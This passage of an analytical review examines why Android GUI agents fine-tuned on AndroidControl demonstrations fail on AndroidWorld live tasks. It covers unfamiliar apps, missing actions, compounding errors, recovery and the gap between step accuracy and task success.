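The agents failed 61% of the tasks in the original apps and 73% in the new ones, so the change of app accounts for only about one in six failures in the new apps. Even that share may not be due to unfamiliarity alone, because some of the new apps may be harder to use, and the human check shows only that each task is possible.

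The effect also varies greatly between apps. Tran and colleagues tested 13 agents in all, including two that combine a proprietary model with a separate model for locating elements. On the contact tasks written for AnyAppBench, the 13 agents averaged 66% in Google Contacts and 15% in an app called Connect You. On the new map tasks, they did better in both new apps (43% and 41%) than in the original app, OsmAnd (35%).

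Google's apps also stand out in AnyAppBench's results for individual apps. On the tasks written for the benchmark, average success was about 37 points lower in the replacements for Google Contacts and Google Clock than in those original apps. In the other eight app categories, the drop was at most 17 points. Two categories are little evidence, but they suggest that part of the overall drop comes from whatever makes Google's apps easier. Poor accessibility labels are a less likely cause here than in AndroidControl, because AnyAppBench also provides a screenshot at every step.

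### Telling the agent what to do

An agent might fail in a new app because it can't break the goal into steps. To test this, Tran and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro write a short list of sub-goals from the instruction alone. They gave the list to five agents and compared the results with runs that had no list.

The sub-goals did not close the gap between the original and new apps. For text messages, files, maps, contacts and clocks, overall success rose from 37.8% to 40.9%. The gain was 6.2 points in the original apps and 2.3 in the new ones, so the gap grew, though the margins of error are wide. In the other five categories, success fell from 18.3% to 14.8%. Advice that helped in one app could hurt in another. With sub-goals, success on the contact tasks rose from 48% to 70% in Google Contacts but fell from 35% to 20% in Simple Contacts Pro SE.

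With low-level instructions, by contrast, PaLM 2S became almost equally accurate in Google's apps and third-party ones. AndroidControl's annotators wrote those instructions while looking at the screen, so they could name the control the app uses. An agent given a list written without seeing the app has to find that control itself. Together, the two results suggest that agents often don't know how the particular app works, such as which menu holds an option or which icon saves a contact. The comparison is loose because one study scores recorded steps, the other scores live tasks, and they use different models.

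Tran and colleagues also had two AI judges sort failed runs into six types, including bad planning and choosing the wrong element, but the judges agreed on the type only 26% of the time. We therefore can't use their labels to determine which kind of failure is more common in new apps.

### How much of the drop comes from training

In *UI-Voyager*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained one of the agents, a 4-billion-parameter model, narrowly on AndroidWorld tasks, varying details such as dates, quantities and file names. They report 81.0% on AndroidWorld itself. AnyAppBench takes 48 of its templates from AndroidWorld and adds 52 new ones, so it can test this model on familiar and new tasks in both sets of apps.

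| Agent | AndroidWorld templates, original apps | AndroidWorld templates, new apps | New templates, original apps | New templates, new apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI Voyager-4B | 53.9% | 28.6% | 23.2% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.1% | 52.1% | 79.0% | 58.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.4% | 41.8% | 66.6% | 47.8% |
| Average of 5 GUI-trained models | 37.4% | 24.8% | 31.8% | 22.3% |
| Average of 5 general-purpose models | 44.5% | 31.1% | 48.4% | 33.3% |

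When the app changed, UI Voyager-4B's success rate fell 25.3 points on the AndroidWorld templates but only 4.1 points on the new templates. The second drop is small because the model succeeded only 23.2% of the time on the new templates even in the original apps. In those apps, the 13 agents averaged 46.0% on the AndroidWorld templates and 45.2% on the new ones, so the new templates are not harder in general. UI Voyager-4B's training seems to have taught it particular tasks in particular apps.

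This model's results show that a high score can depend on having practised the same tasks in the same apps. But the model learned from its own attempts, not from recordings of people, so its results don't show what training on AndroidControl's demonstrations would do. *CoAdapt-GUI* (2026) describes an earlier study which found that practice can also help in an app that was initially unfamiliar.

Supervised fine-tuning can't be the whole cause of the drop, and is probably not the main one, because general-purpose models lose about as much. In the new apps, the five models with specialised GUI training kept 66% of their original success rate on the AndroidWorld templates and 70% on the new templates. The five general-purpose models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.1, kept 70% and 69%.

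Tran and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is limited because the training data of most of these models is unknown. Gemini and GPT-5.1 may have trained on AndroidWorld's apps too, in which case their drops could also reflect familiarity with those apps. The test did not include the Huawei group's models, whose training data is known. Almost all of the original AndroidWorld apps are already unfamiliar to those models, so the 11-point drop doesn't measure how much unfamiliar apps lower their scores.

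## Actions and phrasings the demonstrations lack

An agent can navigate an app and still fail because the task requires one action that the demonstrations rarely or never contained. AndroidWorld scores most tasks as all or nothing, so one missing action can leave the agent with no credit for the task.

### A file name that is already filled in

The AppVLM paper, by Papoudakis and colleagues, describes a task that requires recording an audio clip and saving it under a particular name. An earlier version of their agent makes the recording and reaches the file name box, which already contains a default name. The agent types the new name without deleting the old one. If the box held "Recording 1" and the user wanted "interview", the file might end up as "Recording 1interview". AndroidWorld's checker finds no file with the requested name, so the agent fails the task.

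The agent has no single action for deleting text. According to Rawles and colleagues, to replace text it must long-press, select the old text, delete it and type the replacement. Papoudakis and colleagues report in *Succeed or Learn Slowly* that long presses make up only 0.2% of AndroidControl's training steps. That is about 150 of the 74,722 steps (110 to 190, allowing for rounding), so at most about one demonstration in 90 contains a long press.

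Many of those 150 long presses probably have nothing to do with text, since a long press on Android can also select a list item or open a menu. The Huawei group says its agents had never encountered a pre-filled text box in training, but neither of its papers describes searching the dataset for them, so it may contain a few.

Supervised fine-tuning does little to correct this gap, because 150 long presses barely affect the average loss. A model that never long-pressed could still match the demonstrators on 99.8% of the steps.

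The group's explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it, for example by adding demonstrations of text clearing and retraining. They also suggest a second cause, that a 3-billion-parameter model may be too small to work out that the old text must be deleted. AppVLM later learned through live practice to use a long press in this task, but the text-only agent in the September paper failed with a similar text box even after live practice.

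AndroidWorld has a second recording task that doesn't require a file name. Comparing an agent's scores on the two would give only a rough idea of how much the pre-filled box matters, because the version that requires a name is also longer, with a limit of 20 steps instead of 12. The Huawei papers don't report either score.

### Prompted agents miss steps too

Agents with no training on AndroidControl also have trouble replacing text. Rawles and colleagues tested a prompted GPT-4 Turbo agent on a note-editing task. Depending on the random details, the agent has to add text at the top, add it at the bottom, or replace what is there. They ran the task 20 times with one fixed set of details and 20 times with varying details. The agent failed every fixed run but succeeded in some of the varied ones, a statistically significant difference that they attribute partly to the replacement version, which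 needs the long press.

The same test included a task in which the agent had to record an expense and choose its category. The agent could complete the task when the category was visible, as "Housing" was, but consistently failed when it was "Food", which appears only after scrolling sideways through the list. The agent had a scroll action but didn't discover that it could use it there.

This is the clearest evidence that one overlooked gesture can determine whether an agent completes a task, because the app and the goal stay almost the same. But the agent was prompted, so a gap in the demonstrations can't have caused its failure. Some of the fine-tuned agents' trouble with text boxes may likewise occur because the operation is difficult, not because it is rare in AndroidControl.

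### The clipboard

One AndroidWorld task begins "Copy the following text to the clipboard". Papoudakis and colleagues list it among the tasks their agent consistently failed even after live practice. They say the agent had never encountered the clipboard and was unlikely to discover the right actions by chance, because long presses were rare in its training.

A person might do this task by typing the text into any text box, long-pressing it and tapping "Copy". The agent can perform each of those actions, but it has no example of combining them for this purpose.

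The AppVLM paper says that its model had not been exposed to the concept of a clipboard. This can't be quite right for the text-only agent, which is built on Llama-3-8B, because that model's training data almost certainly included web text about copying and pasting. The agent more likely fails to connect the word "clipboard" with a sequence of actions on a phone. The paper doesn't test either explanation.

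### Questions the agent has no way to answer

Some AndroidWorld tasks ask for information, such as how many activities of a certain type the user logged this week. The agent has to report it with a special "answer" action. AndroidControl's recordings contain no such action, so an agent limited to the recorded actions could open the right app, count correctly and still have no way to reply. The Huawei group therefore left these tasks out.

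In *Generalization in Online Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Agents*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) started with UI-TARS-7B-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model that its developers had fine-tuned on a large collection of annotated GUI tasks. The model's list of actions did not include "answer", so Gu and colleagues added it to the prompt.

Before live training, the model still completed none of the information tasks. It completed 23.0% of all 116 tasks, or about 27, so all of those were tasks that change something on the phone. Live training raised its success rate on the easy and medium information tasks, but the model never completed a hard one.

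Listing a new action in the prompt was therefore not enough to make the model succeed. But the zero result doesn't prove that the action was the obstacle, because these tasks also require the model to find and read the right information. UI-TARS-7B-SFT already had an action called "finished", so it may sometimes have found the information and then ended the run without reporting it. Gu and colleagues don't say how the runs failed.

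The AppVLM agent also lacks an action for pressing Enter. AndroidWorld offers one, but Papoudakis and colleagues left it out because AndroidControl doesn't have it. In many apps the agent can tap a search button or a suggestion instead. No one seems to have measured how often the missing action causes a failure.

### Knowing when to stop

A lack of examples doesn't explain every action that agents predict poorly. Li and colleagues added a "terminate" action to every recording, and it makes up about 13,600 of the 70,796 training steps (19%), yet their model predicts it worse than any other action.

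Li and colleagues show this with a confusion matrix, a table that compares the type of action recorded at each step with the type the model predicted. The figures below are for PaLM 2S fine-tuned on the full training set.

| Recorded action | Right type, high-level instruction | Most common mistake | Right type, low-level instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open app | 93.3% | Tap (2.9%) | 98.5% |
| Tap | 88.1% | Scroll (4.6%) | 93.3% |
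| Type | 76.0% | Tap (17.3%) | 84.8% |
| Long-press | 71.4% | Tap (28.6%) | 75.0% |
| Scroll | 70.9% | Tap (17.9%) | 90.4% |
| Wait | 68.6% | Tap (14.1%) | 76.0% |
| Go back | 64.9% | Tap (23.9%) | 93.7% |
| Terminate | 38.6% | Scroll (30.7%) | 67.5% |

The matrix covers only the type of action, so a tap on the wrong button counts as correct. When the model correctly chose to tap, it picked the right element 76.2% of the time, so it got about 67% of recorded taps fully right. The equivalent figure for opening an app is about 80%.

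With only the high-level instruction, the model recognised the end of the task 38.6% of the time. It chose to scroll at 30.7% of the final steps, to tap at 16.0% and to wait at 12.2%. Li and colleagues point out that users rarely mention stopping, waiting or going back. For example, a user asks the agent to download a file without adding that it should then wait. The model has to infer these steps from the screen and from how such tasks usually go.

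The low-level results suggest that the model's trouble isn't only in judging whether the goal has been reached. Li and colleagues gave the inserted step the low-level instruction "terminate", yet the model still chose another action about a third of the time.

At a rate of 38.6%, the other 61.4% of tasks wouldn't necessarily fail on a live phone. An extra scroll usually does no harm, and the agent can still stop at the next turn. An extra tap is riskier, since it might turn Bluetooth back on. Stopping too early is worse still, because the agent can't take any further action. The model predicted "terminate" at 5.1% of the steps where the demonstrator scrolled and 1.3% of the steps where they tapped.

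In the Huawei group's live tests, a run ends as soon as the phone reaches the right state, so the agents don't have to decide when to stop and have no "terminate" action.

Prompted agents can also have trouble recognizing that a task is complete. Rawles and colleagues report that their agents sometimes struggled with tasks that only require confirming a setting, such as checking that Wi-Fi is on.

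### The long-press figures rest on very few cases

The 71.4% for long presses comes from very few cases, so it is weak evidence that they are about as easy as scrolling. AndroidControl's processed test data has 7,897 steps, so at a rate of 0.2% we'd expect about 16 long presses. The percentage fits 5 out of 7 or 10 out of 14. Even with 14 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 88%.

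When the model correctly chose a long press, it pressed the right element 60.0% of the time, which fits 3 out of 5 or 6 out of 10. It got both the action and the element right for about 43% of the recorded long presses.

These figures don't contradict the Huawei group's account of the pre-filled box. They cover only screens where a demonstrator used a long press, and those situations may resemble the ones in the training set. They don't show whether the model would long-press to clear a text box if no demonstrator had done so. The model predicted a long press at only 0.1% of the steps where the demonstrator tapped.

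### Wording and habits

Goals in AndroidControl also tend to be longer than those in AndroidWorld. One 20-word goal is to launch the Amazon app, search for a brand of basmati rice and add 5 kg of it to the cart. It names the app and lists the main steps in order, while "Turn wifi off" gives only the result. A model that has learned to follow steps listed in the goal might do worse when it has to work them out itself.

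But the difference in wording can't be a serious obstacle everywhere. The Wi-Fi and Bluetooth tasks have some of the shortest goals in AndroidWorld, and Papoudakis and colleagues give them as examples of tasks their fine-tuned model could do. Some harder tasks have goals as long as AndroidControl's. In one, with a 33-word goal, the agent has to open a file in Chrome, press a button five times and enter the product of the numbers it displays. If wording were the main problem, we'd expect more trouble with the toggles and less with tasks like this one.

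The wording of the toggle goals also matches AndroidControl. Annotators for that dataset could leave out the name of an obvious app, and Li and colleagues gave Settings as an example, so a goal that doesn't mention Settings is normal for a model trained on these demonstrations.

The Huawei group mentions the difference in style but doesn't measure its effect. One way to measure it would be to rewrite AndroidWorld's goals in AndroidControl's style and run the same model on both versions.

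Some habits from the demonstrations also don't fit the live test. Demonstrators typically waited after opening an app, and the recordings include that wait as a separate action. Papoudakis and colleagues explain that AndroidWorld already pauses for two seconds after every action. An agent that copies the habit therefore wastes a step each time it opens an app. This should rarely cause a failure, because AndroidWorld's step limits are loose, but it does affect step accuracy.

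### What a settings toggle needs

Turning Bluetooth off requires none of the rare or missing actions. The agent opens Settings, perhaps scrolls, and taps a few times, without having to clear old text or answer a question. Opening apps and tapping are also the two actions the fine-tuned PaLM 2S predicted best.

The missing actions fit the pattern of successes, but that doesn't show that they cause most of the failures. Many harder tasks, such as adding a recipe, also consist mainly of taps and typing. *Succeed or Learn Slowly* gives four reasons for its agent's persistent failures: unfamiliar interactions, a lack of memory, a lack of visual input and long tasks. The paper gives an example of each but doesn't count how many failures fall into each group, and it notes that many of the hardest tasks belong to several.

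The brightness tasks in Settings could help show whether an agent fails because it lacks an action or because the app is unfamiliar or the task is long. They are as short as the Bluetooth and Wi-Fi tasks but use a slider instead of a switch. AppVLM has no action for dragging a slider to a chosen position. Its scroll actions have a direction but no target, and its taps land in the centre of an element, so a tap on the slider would probably set the brightness to about half. If an agent could operate the switches but not the slider, the missing action would be the most likely reason. The Huawei group has probably run these tasks, since they aren't among the types it says it removed, but it hasn't published the scores.

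## Why longer tasks fail more often

Toggling a setting avoids the rare actions and also takes few steps. Longer tasks are harder because each extra step is another chance to make a mistake, and a mistake can lead to screens that no demonstrator visited. The agent also has more to plan and remember.

### How mistakes add up

If an agent takes the right action with probability p at every step, independently of the other steps, it gets through n steps without a mistake with probability pⁿ. An agent that is right at 90% of steps gets through five steps without a mistake 59% of the time. Li and colleagues calculate that it would have to be right at about 99% of steps to get through all five 95% of the time. They call this the "weakest link effect", because one failed step can be enough to stop the agent from completing the task.

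Another test measured how accuracy changes with length in AndroidControl's recordings. A recording counted as correct only if the fully fine-tuned PaLM 2S predicted every action in it from the high-level instruction. The model did so for 21.3% of five-step recordings and 7.6% of six-step ones. Its step accuracy was between 64% and 71% at these lengths and stayed roughly flat as recordings got longer.

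With p between 64% and 71%, the formula predicts that the model gets 11% to 18% of five-step recordings entirely right, and 7% to 13% of six-step ones. These predictions are about the right size, but they don't explain why the measured rate fell by almost two thirds from five steps to six, when one more step should lower it by about a third. Perhaps p was 71% for the five-step recordings and 64% for the six-step ones. The formula would then give 18.0% and 6.9%, close to what Li and colleagues found, and much of the drop would come from slightly harder steps in the six-step group.

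The formula also assumes that all steps are equally difficult. Real steps aren't, which can make its predictions too low or too high. They are too low when some tasks are easier than others. For example, if an agent gets 90% of steps right in half of its tasks and 50% in the other half, its average is 70%. The formula then predicts 17% success on five-step tasks and 0.5% on fifteen-step tasks. The actual rates are 31% and 10%, and nearly all of the successes are in the easier half.

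The formula overestimates the success rate when some steps in a task are much harder than the rest. For example, the fine-tuned model recognised only 38.6% of the "terminate" steps, so it could have got at most about 39% of recordings entirely right, even if it predicted every other step correctly.

PaLM 2L, a larger model that Li and colleagues tested without fine-tuning, was less accurate. It got about 35% of steps right and never got every step right in a recording of more than five steps. This is unsurprising, because the formula predicts only a 0.2% chance of getting six steps in a row right.

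In all of these tests, the model receives the demonstrator's screen and history at every step, even after a wrong prediction. So none of the decline comes from the model's mistakes taking it to the wrong screen.

### The theory of compounding errors

On a live phone, a wrong tap determines what the agent sees next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors can compound when a model learns from demonstrations and then acts on its own. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as a bound:

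J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Here J is the total cost over T steps, with a cost of at most 1 per step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and π* is the demonstrator's policy and π the model's. The error rate ε is the chance that the model departs from the demonstrator in a situation the demonstrator visited, such as a particular screen. The bound contains T twice because the model can make its first mistake at any of T steps, and that mistake can spoil up to T steps after it.

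In some tasks, mistakes grow faster than the length of the task. Ross and colleagues cite a model that predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. In training it is always given the correct previous item, but in use it is given its own prediction, so one error makes the following items wrong until another error cancels it. With an error rate of 1%, their formula gives an average of 0.52 mistakes over 10 items and 1.86 over 20, so doubling the length here multiplies the mistakes by about 3.6.

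AndroidWorld scores a task once, at the end, so a run can lose at most one point however many steps go wrong. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that with this kind of scoring, the classical bound grows in proportion to the number of steps instead of its square. With an error rate of 1% per step, fifteen steps can lower the success rate by at most 15 percentage points.

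The formula pⁿ already counts any task with a mistake as a failure. Landing on an unfamiliar screen after a mistake therefore can't push success below pⁿ, provided that p is the agent's accuracy on the screens it meets before its first mistake. It does harm by taking away the agent's chance to recover. An agent that is right at 80% of steps and repairs half of its mistakes does about as well as one that is right at 90% and repairs none. Those repairs raise success from 51% to 73% on a three-step task and from 3.5% to 21% on a fifteen-step task, so a long task depends much more on the ability to recover.

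### When length need not matter

Foster and colleagues also prove a more surprising result, for the same type of loss that supervised fine-tuning uses. Let m be the number of demonstrations, R the largest possible total reward and |Π| the number of policies the model could learn. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the model's expected reward falls short of the demonstrator's by no more than

8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / m

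Task length doesn't appear in this bound because the proof compares whole runs instead of single steps. Until the model and the demonstrator first disagree, they visit the same screens, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whichever is in control. The model can therefore learn to avoid disagreement from the demonstrator's runs alone.

This is consistent with pⁿ. A fifteen-step demonstration contains three times as many training steps as a five-step one, so training on the same number of longer demonstrations can make the model accurate enough at each step to make up for the extra steps. If per-step accuracy stays the same, longer tasks still fail more often.

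The result holds only if the total reward doesn't grow with task length, which is true of a pass/fail task. The model must use the same parameters at every step, as language models do, and be able to represent the demonstrator's policy. The bound above also assumes that the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation. If the demonstrator's actions vary, the shortfall shrinks more slowly as demonstrations are added, though in a pass/fail task it still doesn't depend on length. Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and found that performance relative to the demonstrator stayed the same or improved slightly as the tasks got longer.

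A model trained on AndroidControl and tested on AndroidWorld doesn't meet these conditions. The theory assumes that the demonstrations come from the environment in which the model will act, but AndroidControl and AndroidWorld mostly use different apps. AndroidControl's short recordings also give little practice on long tasks. And the annotators could remember earlier screens while the agent can't, so in some tasks no choice of weights would let the model reproduce what they did. Foster and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not hold when a model can't represent the demonstrator's policy.

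### Learning to recover

Ross and colleagues show that growth can be linear even when costs add up at every step, if mistakes are easy to repair. Their second bound is J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε, where u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over afterwards. On a phone, u is small for opening the wrong menu, because pressing "back" repairs it, and large for sending a message to the wrong person.

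In this bound, ε is the model's error rate on the screens it reaches itself, so accuracy on the demonstrator's screens is not enough. To address this, Ross and colleagues propose DAgger, which lets the model act, asks the demonstrator for the right action on every screen the model reaches, adds these answers to the training data and trains the model again.

AndroidControl's annotators had to avoid unnecessary actions, so its demonstrations should contain few detours or corrected mistakes. The model also receives a history of past actions and their outcomes, and Li and colleagues note that in recordings the outcome is most likely "successful". On a live phone an action can fail, and the model has had little training in what to do next.

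*AndroidFlux* (October 2026) directly measures how well agents recover from mistakes. It takes failed AndroidWorld runs by various agents, identifies the first mistake in each that could still be repaired, and starts other agents just before or just after that mistake. Each agent receives the earlier steps as if they were its own, with no indication that anything has gone wrong. A language model located the mistakes in the larger of the benchmark's two sets, which has 312 cases from 104 tasks. The table gives several agents' success rates on that set.

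| Agent | From the start of the task | Just before the mistake | Just after the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.0-7B-SFT | 19.2% | – | 13.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 49.0% | 36.9% | 29.5% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 56.7% | 40.4% | 27.2% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 62.5% | 49.7% | 44.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5% | 62.2% | 58.3% |
| Gemini Flash 3.8 | 58.7% | 58.3% | 61.5% |
| MobileRun (with Gemini Flash 3.0) | 79.8% | 69.9% | 67.0% |

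Across 18 agents, undoing the mistake raised success by about 7 points on average, less than one might expect if mistakes usually caused the task to fail. But the benchmark leaves out mistakes that no agent could repair, and an agent that starts just before a mistake may make it again.

UI-TARS-1.0-7B-SFT is the closest match in the table to a model trained only on demonstrations. It succeeded in 19.2% of cases from a clean start and 13.5% after the mistake. It therefore kept 70% of its success rate, almost the same as the much stronger GUI-Owl-1.5-8B (71%). On the smaller set, in which people located the mistakes, it succeeded in 13 of 80 cases both from the start and after the mistake. The paper concludes that imitation-trained models are far less robust than agents with specialised reinforcement learning, but these figures don't show that this model is unusually bad at recovering, because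 it is also weak from a clean start. The comparison is also imperfect, because an agent that starts partway through a task has some correct steps already done for it.

The most helpful correction depends on how late in the task the mistake occurs. Undoing a mistake raised success by 8.8 points if it came after three steps or fewer, but by only 3.4 points if it came after seven or more. For these late mistakes, it helped more to leave the mistake in place and supply one good next action, which raised success by 5.9 points compared with a bad next action. The paper's explanation is that a late mistake follows a long history, so the agent needs the right action more than another attempt. This is consistent with recovery getting harder as a task goes on, although the pattern was weak for UI-TARS-1.0-7B-SFT.

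The benchmark also sorts first mistakes by type. Nine of UI-TARS-1.0-7B-SFT's 12 first mistakes were "stagnation", in which the agent repeats a failed action or goes back and forth between screens. Stagnation also accounted for 55 of Gemini Flash's 72 first mistakes, so it isn't limited to fine-tuned models.

### Working out the next step

A longer task also requires more decisions about what to do next. Comparing results for AndroidControl's two levels of instruction gives a rough measure of how hard these decisions are. On the in-domain test set, the fully fine-tuned PaLM 2S got 70.8% of steps right with only the high-level instruction. Adding a description of the step raised this to 83.2%, removing about two fifths of the errors.

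That difference grows quickly over several steps. If accuracy is the same at every step, 70.8% accuracy gives an 18% chance of getting five steps right, and 83.2% gives a 40% chance.

Poor planning explains at most part of the gap. If two routes lead to the same result, the low-level instruction also shows which one the demonstrator took. Li and colleagues dropped steps with no low-level instruction, so the two figures don't cover exactly the same steps.

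Later agents show gaps at least as large on longer tasks. *AndroidLens* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes 571 tasks in English and Chinese apps, averaging 26 steps each. It too measures accuracy on recorded steps with and without a description of each step, and it accepts some alternative routes of equal length.

| Model and test | Step described | Only the goal | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
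| PaLM 2S, AndroidControl (in-domain) | 83.2% | 70.8% | 12.4 |
| UI-TARS-7B-DPO, AndroidLens | 81.3% | 51.2% | 30.1 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, AndroidLens | 77.2% | 54.2% | 23.0 |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B, AndroidLens | 71.3% | 43.3% | 28.1 |
| Aguvis-7B, AndroidLens | 64.3% | 12.2% | 52.1 |
| OS-Atlas-7B-Pro, AndroidLens | 49.0% | 36.1% | 12.9 |

Aguvis-7B carried out almost two thirds of the steps when given an instruction for each one, but chose the right action only about one time in eight when given just the goal. Cao and colleagues attribute the largest gaps to a lack of memory, since Aguvis-7B and AgentCPM-GUI receive no history. Without a history, a model has to infer from a single screen how much of a 26-step task is done.

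The apps, models and task lengths all differ from AndroidControl's, so the larger gaps can't be attributed to length alone. Some of these models were trained with reinforcement learning as well as fine-tuned on demonstrations.

Cao and colleagues also ran 110 of the tasks on real phones, with a limit of 50 steps each. UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 10.0% of them but reached 46.3% of the intermediate goals on average. Agents reached a smaller share of these goals in tasks that take people more steps. They often completed the early parts and then lost track of the task, and some got stuck in endless loops.

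The live runs were worse in some respects, but UI-TARS-1.5-7B's average progress was twice as high on real phones as on the recordings, where it was only 23.3%. Cao and colleagues think this is because an agent on a live phone can retry and correct its mistakes. The live test used fewer tasks and had GPT-4o judge progress, but the difference also suggests that many mistakes can be corrected.

### Past actions without past screens

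An agent that keeps a history of its actions but not its past screens still has some memory. In Li and colleagues' version, an entry may show that the agent tapped "Search" or typed "lord of the rings". The agent can therefore recall what it typed, and sometimes which items it has already dealt with, but not anything it only read.

Papoudakis and colleagues give the example of a Chrome task in which the agent must enter the product of several displayed numbers. By the end, the history contains five taps on the same button and none of the numbers. Two runs with different numbers can therefore give the model the same input but require different answers, so the model can only guess, however accurate it is at other steps. Training on such a task would teach the model to type a plausible number, because the demonstrator's answer depends on numbers missing from the input.

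Copying information between apps causes the same difficulty. An agent that reads a recipe in one app and enters it in another can no longer see the ingredients after it switches. Cao and colleagues found that agents did worse on tasks with several goals and had trouble keeping track of earlier states when they moved between apps.

An agent that can't access earlier screens may also be unable to tell whether an action worked. If a tap changes nothing, the agent can't detect this by comparing the current screen with the previous one. An agent that also keeps only its last few actions has even less information. At the fifteenth step of a task, AppVLM's input includes its last five actions but not the nine before those.

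Papoudakis and colleagues say they left out past screens because input length is limited and they were concerned about overloading the model. They suggest adding a short summary of each past screen, which several prompted agents already do with GPT-4o. They don't compare the same agent with and without these summaries, so we don't know how many failures the summaries would prevent. Toggling a setting hardly requires them, since the current screen shows whether the switch is on.

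### A toggle and a fifteen-step task

Turning Bluetooth off can take three steps if the run ends as soon as the switch is off. The table compares this task with a fifteen-step task at the same accuracy per step, assuming that mistakes are independent and the agent never corrects them.

| Accuracy per step | Three steps | Fifteen steps |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 34.3% | 0.5% |
| 80% | 51.2% | 3.5% |
| 90% | 72.9% | 20.6% |
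| 95% | 85.7% | 46.3% |
| 99% | 97.0% | 86.0% |

An agent can therefore look competent on toggles and nearly helpless on long tasks without being any worse at the individual steps.

If every easy task in AndroidWorld took three steps, the fine-tuned Llama-3's 38.9% score on those tasks would imply an accuracy of 73% per step, and the model would complete only 0.9% of fifteen-step tasks. Its actual scores fall less steeply, to 9.5% on medium tasks and 4.2% on hard ones. With the same accuracy per step, medium tasks would need to be about 2.5 times as long as easy ones to produce these scores, and hard tasks 3.4 times as long. AndroidWorld's tasks vary in length by at least that much, since its toggles take about five steps and nine templates take more than 20.

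So length alone could produce a decline as large as the one the Huawei group measured, but it may not be the only cause, since unfamiliar apps, rare actions and the need for memory would also lower accuracy on harder tasks.

The models also seem to have passed and failed mostly the same tasks in every run, though there were only three runs of each. If chance decided every attempt separately, the total number of successes should vary by about three and a half tasks from run to run. The published margins of error imply a variation of about two tasks for the fine-tuned Llama-3 and less than one for OS-Atlas-Pro. A longer task would still be riskier, because it is more likely to include a step the model can't do. But if a task repeats the same few steps, the chance of success would fall more slowly than pⁿ, since a model that can add one recipe to Broccoli can probably add a second.

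## Why accuracy on recorded steps hides the failure

Step accuracy is a poor predictor of these failures. AppVLM-base, which was trained only on AndroidControl, had the highest step accuracy in its paper, at 73.9% on the in-domain test set. On a live phone it completed 11.4% of the AndroidWorld tasks, fewer than any other agent that Papoudakis and colleagues ran themselves.

The table compares the two measures. In the four later rounds, the group fine-tuned the model on its own successful attempts at AndroidWorld tasks. For the final version, they went back to AppVLM-base and trained it on all the attempts they had collected.

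| Agent | Learned from | Step accuracy, in-domain | Step accuracy, unseen apps | Live success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | Prompt only | 31.5% | 30.9% | 22.0% |
| T3A | Prompt only | 56.1% | 54.2% | 41.9% |
| M3A | Prompt only | 60.8% | 60.4% | 36.6% |
| Llama-3 | AndroidControl | 65.5% | 57.1% | 17.5% |
| AppVLM-base | AndroidControl | 73.9% | 65.4% | 11.4% |
| AppVLM, round 1 | AndroidControl, then live attempts | 72.5% | – | 17.9% |
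| AppVLM, round 2 | AndroidControl, then live attempts | 71.0% | – | 23.2% |
| AppVLM, round 3 | AndroidControl, then live attempts | 66.0% | – | 30.5% |
| AppVLM, round 4 | AndroidControl, then live attempts | 64.3% | – | 35.0% |
| AppVLM, final | AndroidControl, then live attempts | 69.0% | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| AppVLM-AWO | Live attempts only | 29.8% | – | 22.4% |

### Steps and tasks are different units

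Much of the gap between 73.9% and 11.4% arises because the first figure measures single steps and the second measures whole tasks. If its mistakes are independent, a model that gets 73.9% of steps right will get five in a row right 22% of the time. Almost all AndroidWorld apps are new to AppVLM-base, so its 65.4% accuracy in unseen apps is a better guide, and at that rate it would get five in a row right 12% of the time. This is close to 11.4% partly by luck, since many AndroidWorld tasks take more than five steps and a live agent can sometimes recover from a mistake.

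Apple's 3-billion-parameter model Ferret-UI Lite shows a similar gap. It got 86.6% of AndroidControl steps right with low-level instructions and 68.9% with high-level ones, and it completed 28.0% of AndroidWorld's tasks, averaged over five runs (Yang, Dou and colleagues, *Ferret-UI Lite*, 2025). The paper calls all three figures "success rates", which makes the first two easy to misread as shares of tasks. At 68.9% per step, the formula gives 16% success on five-step tasks, so the live result is better than the offline one would suggest.

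Ferret-UI Lite also learned from synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A version trained only on human-annotated recordings completed 13.7% of the tasks, close to AppVLM-base's rate, but Yang and colleagues don't give its step accuracy.

The change of unit can't explain why the agents' ranking changes. If two agents face the same tasks and the formula holds, the one with higher step accuracy should also complete more tasks.

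### Rankings that reverse

AppVLM-base beat Llama-3 by 8.4 points on recorded steps but lost to it by 6.1 points on live tasks. M3A beat T3A by 4.7 points on recorded steps but lost by 5.3 points on live tasks. Each of these live differences is only four or five tasks out of 82, so neither is strong evidence alone. SeeAct is a clearer case because it matched the demonstrators' actions less than half as often as AppVLM-base but completed almost twice as many tasks.

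The later training rounds show the same thing within one model. Between the first round and the fourth, step accuracy fell from 72.5% to 64.3% while live success rose from 17.9% to 35.0%. AppVLM-AWO, trained without AndroidControl, got fewer than a third of recorded steps right but completed twice as many tasks as AppVLM-base.

These results don't prove that step accuracy is a poor measure in general, because the two tests also use different tasks and apps. AppVLM-base learned from AndroidControl, while the later versions learned from attempts at the same AndroidWorld task templates used to test them. Each test therefore favours models trained on similar data. To separate the effect of the scoring method from that of the data, researchers would need to score one agent both ways on the same tasks.

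### Only one route counts

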